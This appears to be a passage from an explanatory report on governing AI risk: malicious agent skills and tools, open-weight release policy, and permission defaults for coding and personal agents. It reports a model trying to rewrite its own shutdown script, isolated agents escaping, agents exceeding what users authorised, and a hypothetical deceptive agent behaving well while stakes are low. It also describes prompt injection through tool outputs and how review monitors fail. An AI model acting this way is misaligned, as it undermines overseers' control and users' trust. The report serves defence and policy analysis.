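Scanners vary widely in accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested six on 100 malicious and 100 safe skills. Their own scanner caught 92% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5% of the safe ones. Cisco's caught slightly more but flagged nearly a quarter of the safe ones. Another passed 96% of the malicious skills and only 75% of the safe ones, so the skills it passed were more often malicious than safe. Wang and colleagues were testing their own product, and they used attacks that people had already discovered,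 so new attacks may be harder to catch. A registry that advertises scanning should at least publish its scanner's error rates.

Running a tool in a test environment can reveal harmful behavior that reading it does not, but only if the tool misbehaves during the test. Liu and colleagues ran each suspicious skill for up to 60 seconds at a time. In a sample of the skills they hadn't confirmed as malicious, 93% contained triggers that the test had not activated, so their count of 157 malicious skills is a minimum.

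Reviewers can compare the permissions a tool requests with its purpose. A calculator, for example, doesn't need internet access. One skill named "math-calculator" contained code that gave an attacker control of the user's computer. This check works only if the system limits each tool to the permissions it requested, because a skill that gets all the user's privileges by default doesn't need to request any suspicious ones.

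### Fifty tools and a good scanner

Wang and colleagues' scanner performed about as well as the test in the earlier example, which catches 90% of harmful components and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. Suppose a registry uses such a scanner on 10,000 tools, of which 2% are malicious.

| | Malicious | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Passed | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |

As before, about 0.2% of those that pass are malicious, but an organisation rarely installs just one tool. If it picks 50 at random from those that passed, the chance that at least one is malicious is

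1 − (1 − 20/9,330)^50 ≈ 10%

Without the scanner it would be 64%. The result depends heavily on how common malicious tools are:

| Share of tools that are malicious | Chance of at least one in 50, no scan | After the scan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27% (confirmed by Wang and colleagues) | 12% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 64% | 10% |
| 12% (ClawHub in February 2026) | Nearly 100% | 51% |

A registry can move from the first row to the last within a week, because ClawHub's first malicious uploads and Koi's audit were only days apart. An organisation's January risk estimate could have been badly wrong by February.

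Adding more scanners may not help much, because scanners, like AI models used as checks, can miss the same things. Zahn, in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, reports that one of the "improved" skills was still available in the skills.sh directory after passing three security scans. Three independent scanners of this quality would all miss the same malicious tool only once in a thousand times, so shared blind spots are a more likely explanation than chance.

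### Approving a version, not a name

These figures describe a tool on the day someone scans it. Suppose each of the organisation's 50 tools gets one update a month, and one update in 10,000 is malicious. Over a year the organisation would install 600 updates and have about a 6% chance of installing at least one malicious update, even if every tool was safe at first.

Approval should therefore apply to one exact version. The simplest way to do this is to record a cryptographic hash of the approved files and block anything that doesn't match. An update then counts as a new component, and whoever wants it has to supply evidence about what changed, which for postmark-mcp was one new line.

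Pinning a version is harder when part of the tool is hosted elsewhere. In June 2026, AIR built a harmless skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web address. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's count, reached 26,000 agents. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, followed the public record of the skill's review and explains that AIR changed the instructions at that address after the skill had passed. The approved file stayed the same, so checking its hash would not have detected the change. A reviewer should reject a skill that takes instructions from an outside address, or require the author to include those instructions in the package.

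A remote MCP server raises the same difficulty. Workloft hashes each approved tool's name, description and inputs every day and raises an alert if any of them changes. This catches a hidden instruction added to the description but not a change in the tool's code. It also misses any problem that was already there when the first hash was recorded. The server's owner can change too. OX Security found six server addresses on expired domains that anyone could buy for $4 to $12 a year, and the buyer would receive requests from any agent still set up to use them.

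Organisations can also wait before installing an update. A two-week delay would have avoided the bad version of postmark-mcp, though not the fake coding skills. Waiting works here even if many organisations do it, because Koi's automated system found the malicious line by examining the package, not through a victim's complaint. The delay also postpones fixes for known security flaws, so those updates need a faster review.

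### When staff go around the rules

An organisation that uses default-deny loses time and useful tools. The scanner in the example wrongly flags 490 safe tools, but no single organisation has to examine them all. If an organisation's staff ask for 50 tools, the scanner will flag about three, and someone can review those by hand.

Putting every tool through a slow process is more damaging, because employees may stop asking for approval. Koi observes that developers already adopt AI tools without any security review or record. Suppose a thorough manual review catches 99% of malicious tools but takes so long that staff install 15 of their 50 tools without permission or scanning. The organisation then has about a 27% chance of admitting a malicious tool, compared with 10% if everyone had used the quicker, weaker scanner. With these figures, the thorough review does better only if staff bypass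 it for fewer than about one tool in ten.

This argument supports fast approval far better than it supports default-allow. An organisation can scan low-risk tools automatically within minutes, keep a list of approved alternatives, and reserve manual review for tools that handle money or private data. It can also configure its computers to block unapproved tools instead of relying on a written ban.

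### When isolation can replace proof

The fastest approval is one that doesn't depend on whether the tool is malicious. Suppose a tool that reformats documents would save a firm $1,000, but a malicious version could steal data worth $1 million. By the threshold formula, the firm should admit the tool only if its chance of being malicious is below about 0.1%. A tool that has passed the scanner still has a 0.2% chance, which is too high. Now suppose the firm runs the tool with no internet connection, no passwords and no file access beyond a copy of the document it is reformatting, which limits the loss to $10,000. The threshold rises to about 9%, so the firm can admit even an unscanned tool with a 2% chance of being malicious.

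Isolation moves the burden of proof from the tool's author to whoever built the barrier. This is usually better, because one well-tested barrier can contain thousands of tools. MCP's maintainers similarly advise anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data to rely on network controls or isolation, not on labels. The barrier also needs evidence that it works, as the escape of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents showed.

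Some tools can't do their job from inside such a barrier. An email tool, for example, has to send email. Restricting postmark-mcp to Postmark's servers would not have stopped the blind copies, because they went out through the same service as the real messages. The firm would have needed a separate check that rejected any recipient the user hadn't approved. Less drastic limits are still worthwhile. The Agentic AI Foundation advises people who run tool servers to give each server access only to what its tools need, and to separate read and write permissions.

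Isolating a tool doesn't protect the agent that reads its output. A currency converter with no internet connection could return an instruction to email the company's accounts to a stranger, and the agent might follow it using a different, legitimate tool. The application can prevent this by accepting only a number from the converter, but it can't do the same for a tool that reads web pages, which has to return text.

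The organisation has to consider what an agent can do with all of its tools together. The programmer Simon Willison calls one dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Researchers have demonstrated an attack of this kind with a malicious calendar invitation, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. Fifty tools make 1,225 possible pairs, far too many to review one by one. It is more practical to record which of the three abilities each tool provides and have the application refuse any session that would combine all three. The organisation has to make these records itself, since a malicious tool author would leave out the ability that mattered.

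An agent that answers customers' emails from their account records has to read the emails, look up the records and send replies. Because it needs all three abilities, isolation can't replace proof that its tools are safe, so each tool needs a known publisher, a code review and a fixed version. The organisation still has to decide which actions the agent may take without asking anyone.

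## Releasing model weights

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in weights it has already published cannot delete or change other people's copies, whereas a firm can at least uninstall a tool it finds to be malicious.

The developer also loses some of its safeguards. Part of a hosted model's protection comes from filters on the developer's servers, which downloaded weights do not include. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the company's filters and 12% of the time with them.

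The rest of the protection comes from the model's training, which users can undo with more training. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this to OpenAI's open model in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The model then refused almost no unsafe requests and stayed as capable as before. The developer also cannot see what people do with a model that runs on their own computers.

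Releasing weights rules out most of the arguments a safety case could use. A control argument relies on measures around the model, which the developer no longer chooses. A trustworthiness argument relies on good behaviour that anyone with the weights can train away. That leaves an inability argument, which must hold for every modified version other people might make. It must also hold indefinitely. A safety case for a hosted model only has to hold until the next review, but people may still be finding new uses for published weights five years later.

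### What people gain from open weights

A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company. It also depends less on that company. When US export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market for 19 days in 2026, firms that had built products on it had to wait or switch to another model. The controls could not have shut off a model they had already downloaded.

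*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) describes how open weights benefit research. Companies regularly retire closed models, which makes it impossible to repeat experiments on them, and many studies of a model's internal workings need the weights. Some research, such as simulating how people behave online, including abusive behavior, needs a model without safety filters. Open weights also let people outside a few companies decide what a model should and shouldn't do.

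The evidence on competition is more mixed. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million in computing at 2024 prices, so a small firm gains a lot by starting from someone else's weights. But open weights do little to reduce concentration among chip-makers, and in 2024 the size of the economic benefit was largely undocumented. Firms that customise a model differently may also be less likely to fail at the same time, though copies of one model probably still share many of its flaws.

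### Six steps to marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the case against open models should rest on marginal risk, meaning what a release adds to the dangers people already face. A model that recites facts about a pathogen adds little if the same facts are on Wikipedia. They propose six steps for assessing this, and work through two examples:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Fake sexual images of real people |
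|---|---|---|
| 1. Who would do what? | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | People make images of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. What is the risk already? | Attackers have long had automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping software can do this |
| 3. What defences exist? | Defenders search for flaws first and reward people who report them | Platforms take down known images |
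| 4. What evidence is there of added risk? | No known case of successful misuse | Far easier for amateurs, with real victims |
| 5. How easily can people defend against it? | Defenders can use the models too | With difficulty, since many of the models run on a phone |
| 6. What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep their better access to tools, and use it | Misuse of models already released will continue |

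They concluded that the marginal risk was low in the first case and considerable in the second, so the test doesn't always favour openness. Only one of the seven earlier misuse studies they assessed covered all six steps. They stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but advised policymakers to consider further intervention only once the uncertainty has fallen and the marginal risk has proved significant. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, so the developer can publish the weights if nobody completes the six steps.

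This burden is heavy because the best evidence for step 4 comes from real misuse, which happens only after people have the model. By then, the release can't be undone. The harm from the fake images is now clear, for example, but Kapoor and colleagues accept that stopping the spread of the models is generally no longer feasible.

They acknowledge that the test also doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Its results can also go out of date. Their view of software flaws was reasonable in February 2024, but closed models can now break into hardened networks by themselves. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If that gap holds, someone could publish weights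 with the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027.

### The American decision to monitor

The US government took a similar approach in 2024, after President Biden ordered a report on open weights. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), considered restricting weights, monitoring the risks while staying ready to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time". Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) attributes this conclusion to a marginal risk analysis. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, summarised the finding as insufficient evidence to justify restrictions.

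Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that quantifying marginal risks and benefits is "extremely difficult", even with perfect predictions of a model's performance. If so, whichever side has to provide the numbers will usually lose, and the choice of default may have affected the result more than the evidence did.

The recommendation was still defensible for the models of 2024, and NTIA said it could offer little insight into later ones. But if a government monitors open weights and finds a serious problem, it can restrict only models that haven't been released yet.

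### The argument over Kimi K3

The question returned in July 2026 after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's products (ChinaTechNews, *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026). US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July, technology companies published a letter defending open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signatories argued that relying only on closed models isn't inherently safe, because people can breach or misuse those too.

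Anthropic didn't sign. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he wants compulsory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that open models especially concern him because the developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. In Britain, the Commons committee's *Guardrails for growth* also calls for stronger safeguards.

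The two sides disagree partly about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei rejected the letter's claim that open models necessarily favour defenders. In the post on Anthropic's website, he worries that a capable model could quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while defending against one would take years even in the best case. He wants testing before release to settle such questions. Biology seems to be the best example for his side. In hacking, by contrast, the model that finds a hospital's security flaws can also help the hospital fix them, if it has the staff.

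Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models and has never released an open one, while Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run models themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies.

In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. That would be true of a rule that required developers to monitor users or keep safeguards in place, since no open model could comply. It is less true of a test that measures what a model can do with its safeguards removed. Most open models could pass such a test, and Amodei's opponents also have reason to worry about any model that failed.

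### Who may publish what today

The US government has not banned Chinese open models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, finds that by October the government had not put their developers on its trade blacklist either. The emerging American response combines limits on procurement, technical defences against copying and support for domestic open models. None of these measures requires a developer to prove that its weights are safe.

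A licensing law might also face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections anyway. American courts are very reluctant to let the government stop a publication in advance. If they treated weights as speech, much of the burden of proof could return to the government, whatever the licensing law said.

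The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts open models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk. Neither the EU nor Britain requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, whether open or hosted. The European Commission can order a recall, but this is of little use once people have downloaded the weights.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the Chinese government hasn't decided how to balance openness with "security and controllability", both of which President Xi called for in July. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that state support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models but was not guaranteed to continue. Because most of the capable open models are Chinese, a policy change in Beijing could affect the supply more than any law in Washington or Brussels.

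### OpenAI attacks its own model

No government requires approval to release model weights, so the evidence about open models comes mostly from their developers. They have often reported how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests, which reveals little about what it could do for someone who removes the refusals. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

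OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch. The two main questions are whether such an attacker could bring the model up to the company's High threshold, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

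| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on some tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Little or none |
| Compared with o3, a closed model below High | Worse on all but one of OpenAI's own tests | No better |
| Compared with existing open models | Generally the best, mostly by a small margin | No comparison |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run further tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than an open model from DeepSeek. In the simulated computer networks, every model failed completely without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model didn't reach High in either field, and the results contributed to the decision to release it. That makes the study more consequential than Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose role in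 any decision is unknown.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their supporting software simple, so a real attacker might do better, especially with methods invented later. They also note that some results were uncertain by several percentage points and that most tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

The comparisons are biased in both directions. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open models, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with them, which makes gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. In biology, though, they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse dangerous requests, as an upper limit on what attackers could get from o3 by trickery. Attackers didn't have that version. If o3's safeguards stopped most attackers, an open model with the same ability would give them something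 new. Better safeguards on closed models therefore increase the marginal risk of an equally capable open one.

Despite these faults, it is the right kind of test because it examines the model an attacker would have. Many small developers couldn't afford to repeat it, so a public institute might have to do it for them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't even compare models systematically with what is already available.

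### How fifteen small steps double the risk

Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level without any clear jump. If each new model raises the risk by 5% over the one before, the risk after n releases is 1.05^n times the starting risk.

| Number of releases | Added by the latest | Risk compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.05 times |
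| 5 | 5% | 1.28 times |
| 8 | 5% | 1.48 times |
| 9 | 5% | 1.55 times |
| 15 | 5% | 2.08 times |
| 30 | 5% | 4.32 times |

If a different developer released a model each month, the risk could double in 15 months even though each developer truthfully said that its model was barely more dangerous than what people already had.

A fixed baseline prevents this. If each release raised the risk by 5% and a regulator allowed at most 1.5 times the starting risk, eight releases would pass and the ninth would fail. The ninth developer might complain that its model added the same 5% as the first. A factory can make the same complaint when its neighbours have used up the local pollution limit, but people's health depends on the total pollution.

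However, the limit should apply to expected harm, not to test scores alone. If better defences halved the harm over the same 15 releases, the risk would end only 4% above where it started, and a regulator that looked only at the models would have stopped seven releases needlessly.

A more difficult objection is that refusing the ninth release may achieve only a six-month delay if someone else then publishes a similar model. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all do, nobody holds back. A limit would have to bind all the main open developers, including the Chinese ones.

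### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that uses both moving and fixed baselines. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the policy's three tiers. DeepSeek assigns a tier separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Tier | The model's level in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
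|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The standard assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines", mitigation, tests without outside filters and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The committee's approval and a documented safety margin below the red line |

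A model in L1 doesn't raise the highest level of ability among open models, so L1 releases alone can't produce the steady climb in the example. But developers can still use L1 to follow when others raise that level. Once Moonshot had published Kimi K3, DeepSeek could put any weaker model in L1, even if both models were dangerous. Whether a model belongs in L1 also doesn't depend on how easy it is to run, so a slightly weaker model that works on a laptop could be in L1 and still give many more people a given ability.

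For L2 and L3, the red lines are a fixed baseline. DeepSeek also says it will record each model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk. It approves hosting and publication separately, so a model that is safe enough to host may still fail the test for release. For L3 models, release is denied by default, a rule DeepSeek has adopted while keeping its commitment to open weights.

Outsiders will have trouble checking how strictly DeepSeek applies its AI risk management policy. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. The staff who evaluate models must work independently of those who release them, but the ethics committee includes people from management and the product team as well as the safety team. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) questions whether companies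 will strictly keep promises like these when safety conflicts with profit.

### Delay, staged access and tamper resistance

A developer that isn't sure about a model can host it for a while before publishing the weights. The component discussed earlier had a 2% chance of being harmful, against a threshold of 1%. If six months of hosting exposes four-fifths of harmful models, developers with 1,000 such models would hold back 16 of the 20 harmful ones. Of the 984 they publish, four would be harmful, or about 0.4%, which is below the threshold.

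Hosting a model for some months before releasing its weights probably won't, by itself, expose many of the risks of release, because customers use the hosted model with its filters on and its training intact, and so mostly discover ordinary faults. The developer would need to spend those months attacking a retrained copy. Defenders could also use the time to repair their systems. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes triggers for testing a model again later. Even after the weights are published, a bad result can warn defenders and correct the baseline for the next release.

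Weights given only to approved researchers can still leak. Meta released its first LLaMA model this way in 2023, and the weights soon leaked. If 100 laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of leaking a model, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Having researchers work with the weights on the developer's machines is safer, but they then need the developer's permission, which open weights were supposed to make unnecessary.

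Developers can also try to make safeguards survive retraining. Wallace and colleagues think new methods for this will probably be necessary, because even small open models may eventually reach the High threshold. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. OpenAI roughly halved the biological data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar closed model trained on the full amount. Stricter filtering might work better, but a model with web access can look up things it never learned. Browsing was one of the main reasons the retrained gpt-oss improved at biology.

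A developer that relies on tamper resistance should have to show how much it costs to defeat. Protection that costs $1 million to remove would stop most amateurs, but only until someone pays that much and publishes the unprotected version. And nobody needs to remove it if an equally capable open model comes without it, so tamper resistance will achieve little until the other leading open developers adopt it too.

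## Delegating tasks and authority to agents

Delegating a task to an agent leads to a long series of small decisions, most of them reversible, whereas publishing weights is a single decision that nobody can reverse. Each time the agent tries to read a file, send a message or pay a bill, the software around it can allow the action, refuse it or refer it to a person. An agent fixing a fault in a firm's billing software might take 400 actions in an afternoon. The firm would probably let it read the code freely, never let it delete the customer database, and have it ask a manager before installing the repaired version on the live system.

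Under per-action approval, a person approves each action before it happens. A standing permission covers a class of future actions, such as running tests. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. A standing permission shifts the burden of proof, because the agent can continue until someone notices a problem and withdraws the permission.

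Under least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, a program should have only the access its job requires. The agent fixing the billing software needs the code and some invented customer records to test it on, but not the real database. If the agent can't reach that database, nobody has to judge correctly whether a command to delete it should run.

### What agents can do without asking

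Anthropic's coding agent originally needed the user's approval by default for every file change and command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced this default for individual and team subscribers with "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews risky actions. OpenAI had introduced a similar setting for Codex in April.

| Product and setting | What the agent does without review | Who reviews the rest |
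|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual | Reads files | The user |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Reads files and edits those in the project | An automatic check |
| Codex, default mode | Works inside a sandbox, with limited folders and no free network access | The user |
| Codex, Auto-review | The same | A second AI agent |
| Either product with prompts turned off | Everything | Nobody |

Personal agents have a less clearly defined job. OpenAI launched its version, Dots, in September. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each Dot has its own computer and works across whatever apps its user connects. The user defines what it may do on its own, and a separate check runs before it acts. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager. On 2 December, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more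 people in ChatGPT* that Dots are on by default for Enterprise customers.

According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), users must still approve each purchase by reviewing the items and the total, then confirming with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. OpenAI expects users to replace these approvals over time with standing permissions limited by amount, category or period. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed. That record could count against a user who later disputes a purchase, even if they approved it without reading the details.

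Least privilege is hard to apply to an assistant that looks for ways to help. OpenAI advises users of its ChatGPT agent to enable only the apps that the current task needs, and to avoid requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." But OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes Dots as "built to handle everything". With no single task to go by, users have to limit what Dots can do in each account. For example, they could let it read bank statements but not make transfers. OpenAI lets users set default app permissions before they connect a particular account. This is convenient but risky, because someone who chose a generous default with a calendar in mind might forget about it when connecting their email.

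A user's permission doesn't guarantee that an agent can act, because businesses on the other side of a transaction set their own defaults for agents. United Airlines said in November that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site.

### How people answer permission prompts

Per-action approval is less safe than it looks because people soon stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Most of the actions are presumably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean users are careless.

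Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands when approving an agent's actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline often called approval fatigue. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

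Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% also fits fatigue better than indifference from the start.

Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a standing permission for some commands, and most of those permissions were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at OpenAI, where frustrated users switched to a mode with no limits. Employees do much the same thing when they install tools without permission because approval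 is slow.

Experienced users supervise agents differently from new users. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have replaced approving actions beforehand with watching the agent work. That can work well when a mistake takes several minutes to develop and someone can undo it, but not when the action can't be undone, such as sending an email.

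People pay attention to some requests. When Claude Code presents a plan for the whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections are probably about taste or efficiency rather than danger, but the users must at least have read the plan. It may be better to ask people a few substantial questions than hundreds of small ones.

### Is near-automatic approval still default-deny?

Default-deny requires adequate evidence of safety. An agent that must wait for a person to click "approve" is formally under default-deny, but the click is evidence of safety only if the person would have refused a dangerous action.

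Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. The table combines Anthropic's figures from separate studies, so the results are rough.

| Reviewer | Approves safe commands | Approves dangerous commands | Chance that an approved command is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
| User | 97% | 86% | About 1 in 1,100 |
| Automatic check | 99.6% | 11% | About 1 in 9,000 |

The user's approval hardly changes the risk, so this arrangement is default-allow in practice. The automatic check approves even more commands, but it is much closer to default-deny because the result depends on what the command would do. A high approval rate alone therefore doesn't show which default is in effect. A firm could test this by occasionally planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous command and counting how often its reviewers refuse it.

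Automatic review also leaves people with fewer decisions. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex took 10,000 actions, and 9,280 of them stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three. At ten seconds each, 720 prompts would take two hours, enough time to spend 40 minutes on each of the three remaining questions. However, if the reviewer wrongly approved a dangerous action among the 713, the user would never see it.

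Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of the mode's check on agent actions missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but treated the user's consent as broader than it was. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

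Anthropic's check treats anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user permits it. This is a good default-deny rule, but it needs a strict standard of proof for the user's permission. Permission for a goal shouldn't count as permission for every way of reaching it. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be worse for someone who reads every prompt, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

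### Earned autonomy

Instead of choosing one level of supervision for good, an organisation can relax it as the agent builds up a record. Suppose a clinic lets an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, and loosens its oversight in three stages:

| Patients | What a physician does | Kind of permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Approves every prescription beforehand | Per-action approval |
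| 101–500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | Standing permission with a full check |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Standing permission with a partial check |

If the clinic also limited the AI to a short list of topical treatments, it would be applying the principle of least privilege. This would probably improve safety as much as the physician's review, because no error by the AI could result in an opioid prescription.

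By the rule of three, 100 decisions without an error show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 3%, and 500 lower that limit to 0.6%. If the AI then treated 50,000 people, it could still make up to 300 mistakes. That may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes are likely to be mild and a patient can stop using the product, but that record would be a poor basis for letting the same AI prescribe blood thinners.

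The 0.6% figure also assumes that the physician notices every mistake. If physicians caught errors only as often as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, 500 apparently clean decisions would be consistent with an error rate of about 4.4%. Physicians reviewing prescriptions probably do much better. But approval fatigue is a particular danger here, because a reviewer who stops reading makes the AI's record look cleaner, which can lead to the AI being given more freedom. Mixing a few deliberately wrong prescriptions into the review would show how often physicians catch errors, and therefore how reliable the record is.

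Sampling can also be slow to reveal a decline. Suppose the AI later writes 400 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and the error rate rises to 2%. The chance that a week's sample includes at least one error is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. On average, the physician would take three weeks to find the first error, and by then the AI would have made about 24. A sample this small is adequate when errors cause mild, reversible harm. When the harm could be worse, the physician should check more cases or concentrate on the unusual ones.

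### Why a record on small purchases doesn't justify large ones

Suppose a personal agent has made 200 purchases of about $100 each without a mistake. The upper bound on its error rate is 1.5%. If a mistake loses the whole amount, the expected loss on the next purchase is at most

1.5% × $100 = $1.50

The user might reasonably stop checking purchases of this size. If the agent then asks to make a $100,000 payment, the expected loss could be as high as $1,500 given the same record. To bring that down to $1.50, the user would need 200,000 clean purchases instead of 200.

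Even 200,000 small purchases might not show that an agent can be trusted with large payments. Large payments attract more skilled fraud, and an agent that reliably orders printer paper may never have had to check whether a supplier's new bank details are genuine. A deceptive agent would also have good reason to behave well while the stakes were low.

We can also use these figures to decide when a review is worth interrupting the user. Suppose a review costs $1 of the user's time and the agent's error rate is 1.5%, the upper bound.

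| Reviewer | Saved by reviewing a $100 purchase | Saved by reviewing a $100,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Tired, catches 13.6% of mistakes | $0.20 | $204 |
| Attentive, catches 80% | $1.20 | $1,200 |

A large payment is worth reviewing even when the user is tired, but even an attentive user gains little from reviewing a small purchase. The user is also more likely to pay attention to the large payment if the agent hasn't already asked about 200 small purchases that day.

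A standing permission should limit both the size of each action and the total across all actions, and the agent should not be able to reset the limit on the total. With only a limit of $100 per purchase, an agent could make 1,000 purchases overnight and spend $100,000.

### When the record stops applying

A track record applies to a particular version of an agent doing a particular kind of work, so an update can make it out of date within weeks. Anthropic compared auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review using the versions available on 17 July 2026. When it published the results on 7 August, it noted that OpenAI had since released a version that might perform differently. After an update, an organisation can still use its earlier cases to test the new version. Before letting a new model prescribe acne treatment, the clinic could run it on the first 500 patients' records and have a physician examine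 any prescription that differed from the original.

Giving an agent a new task is a less obvious change because the agent itself stays the same. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's study of its public API, the service through which other companies' programs use its models. Much of the early experience with agents therefore comes from work where people can restore old versions. A firm that is pleased with its coding agent has learned little about how the agent would handle customer refunds.

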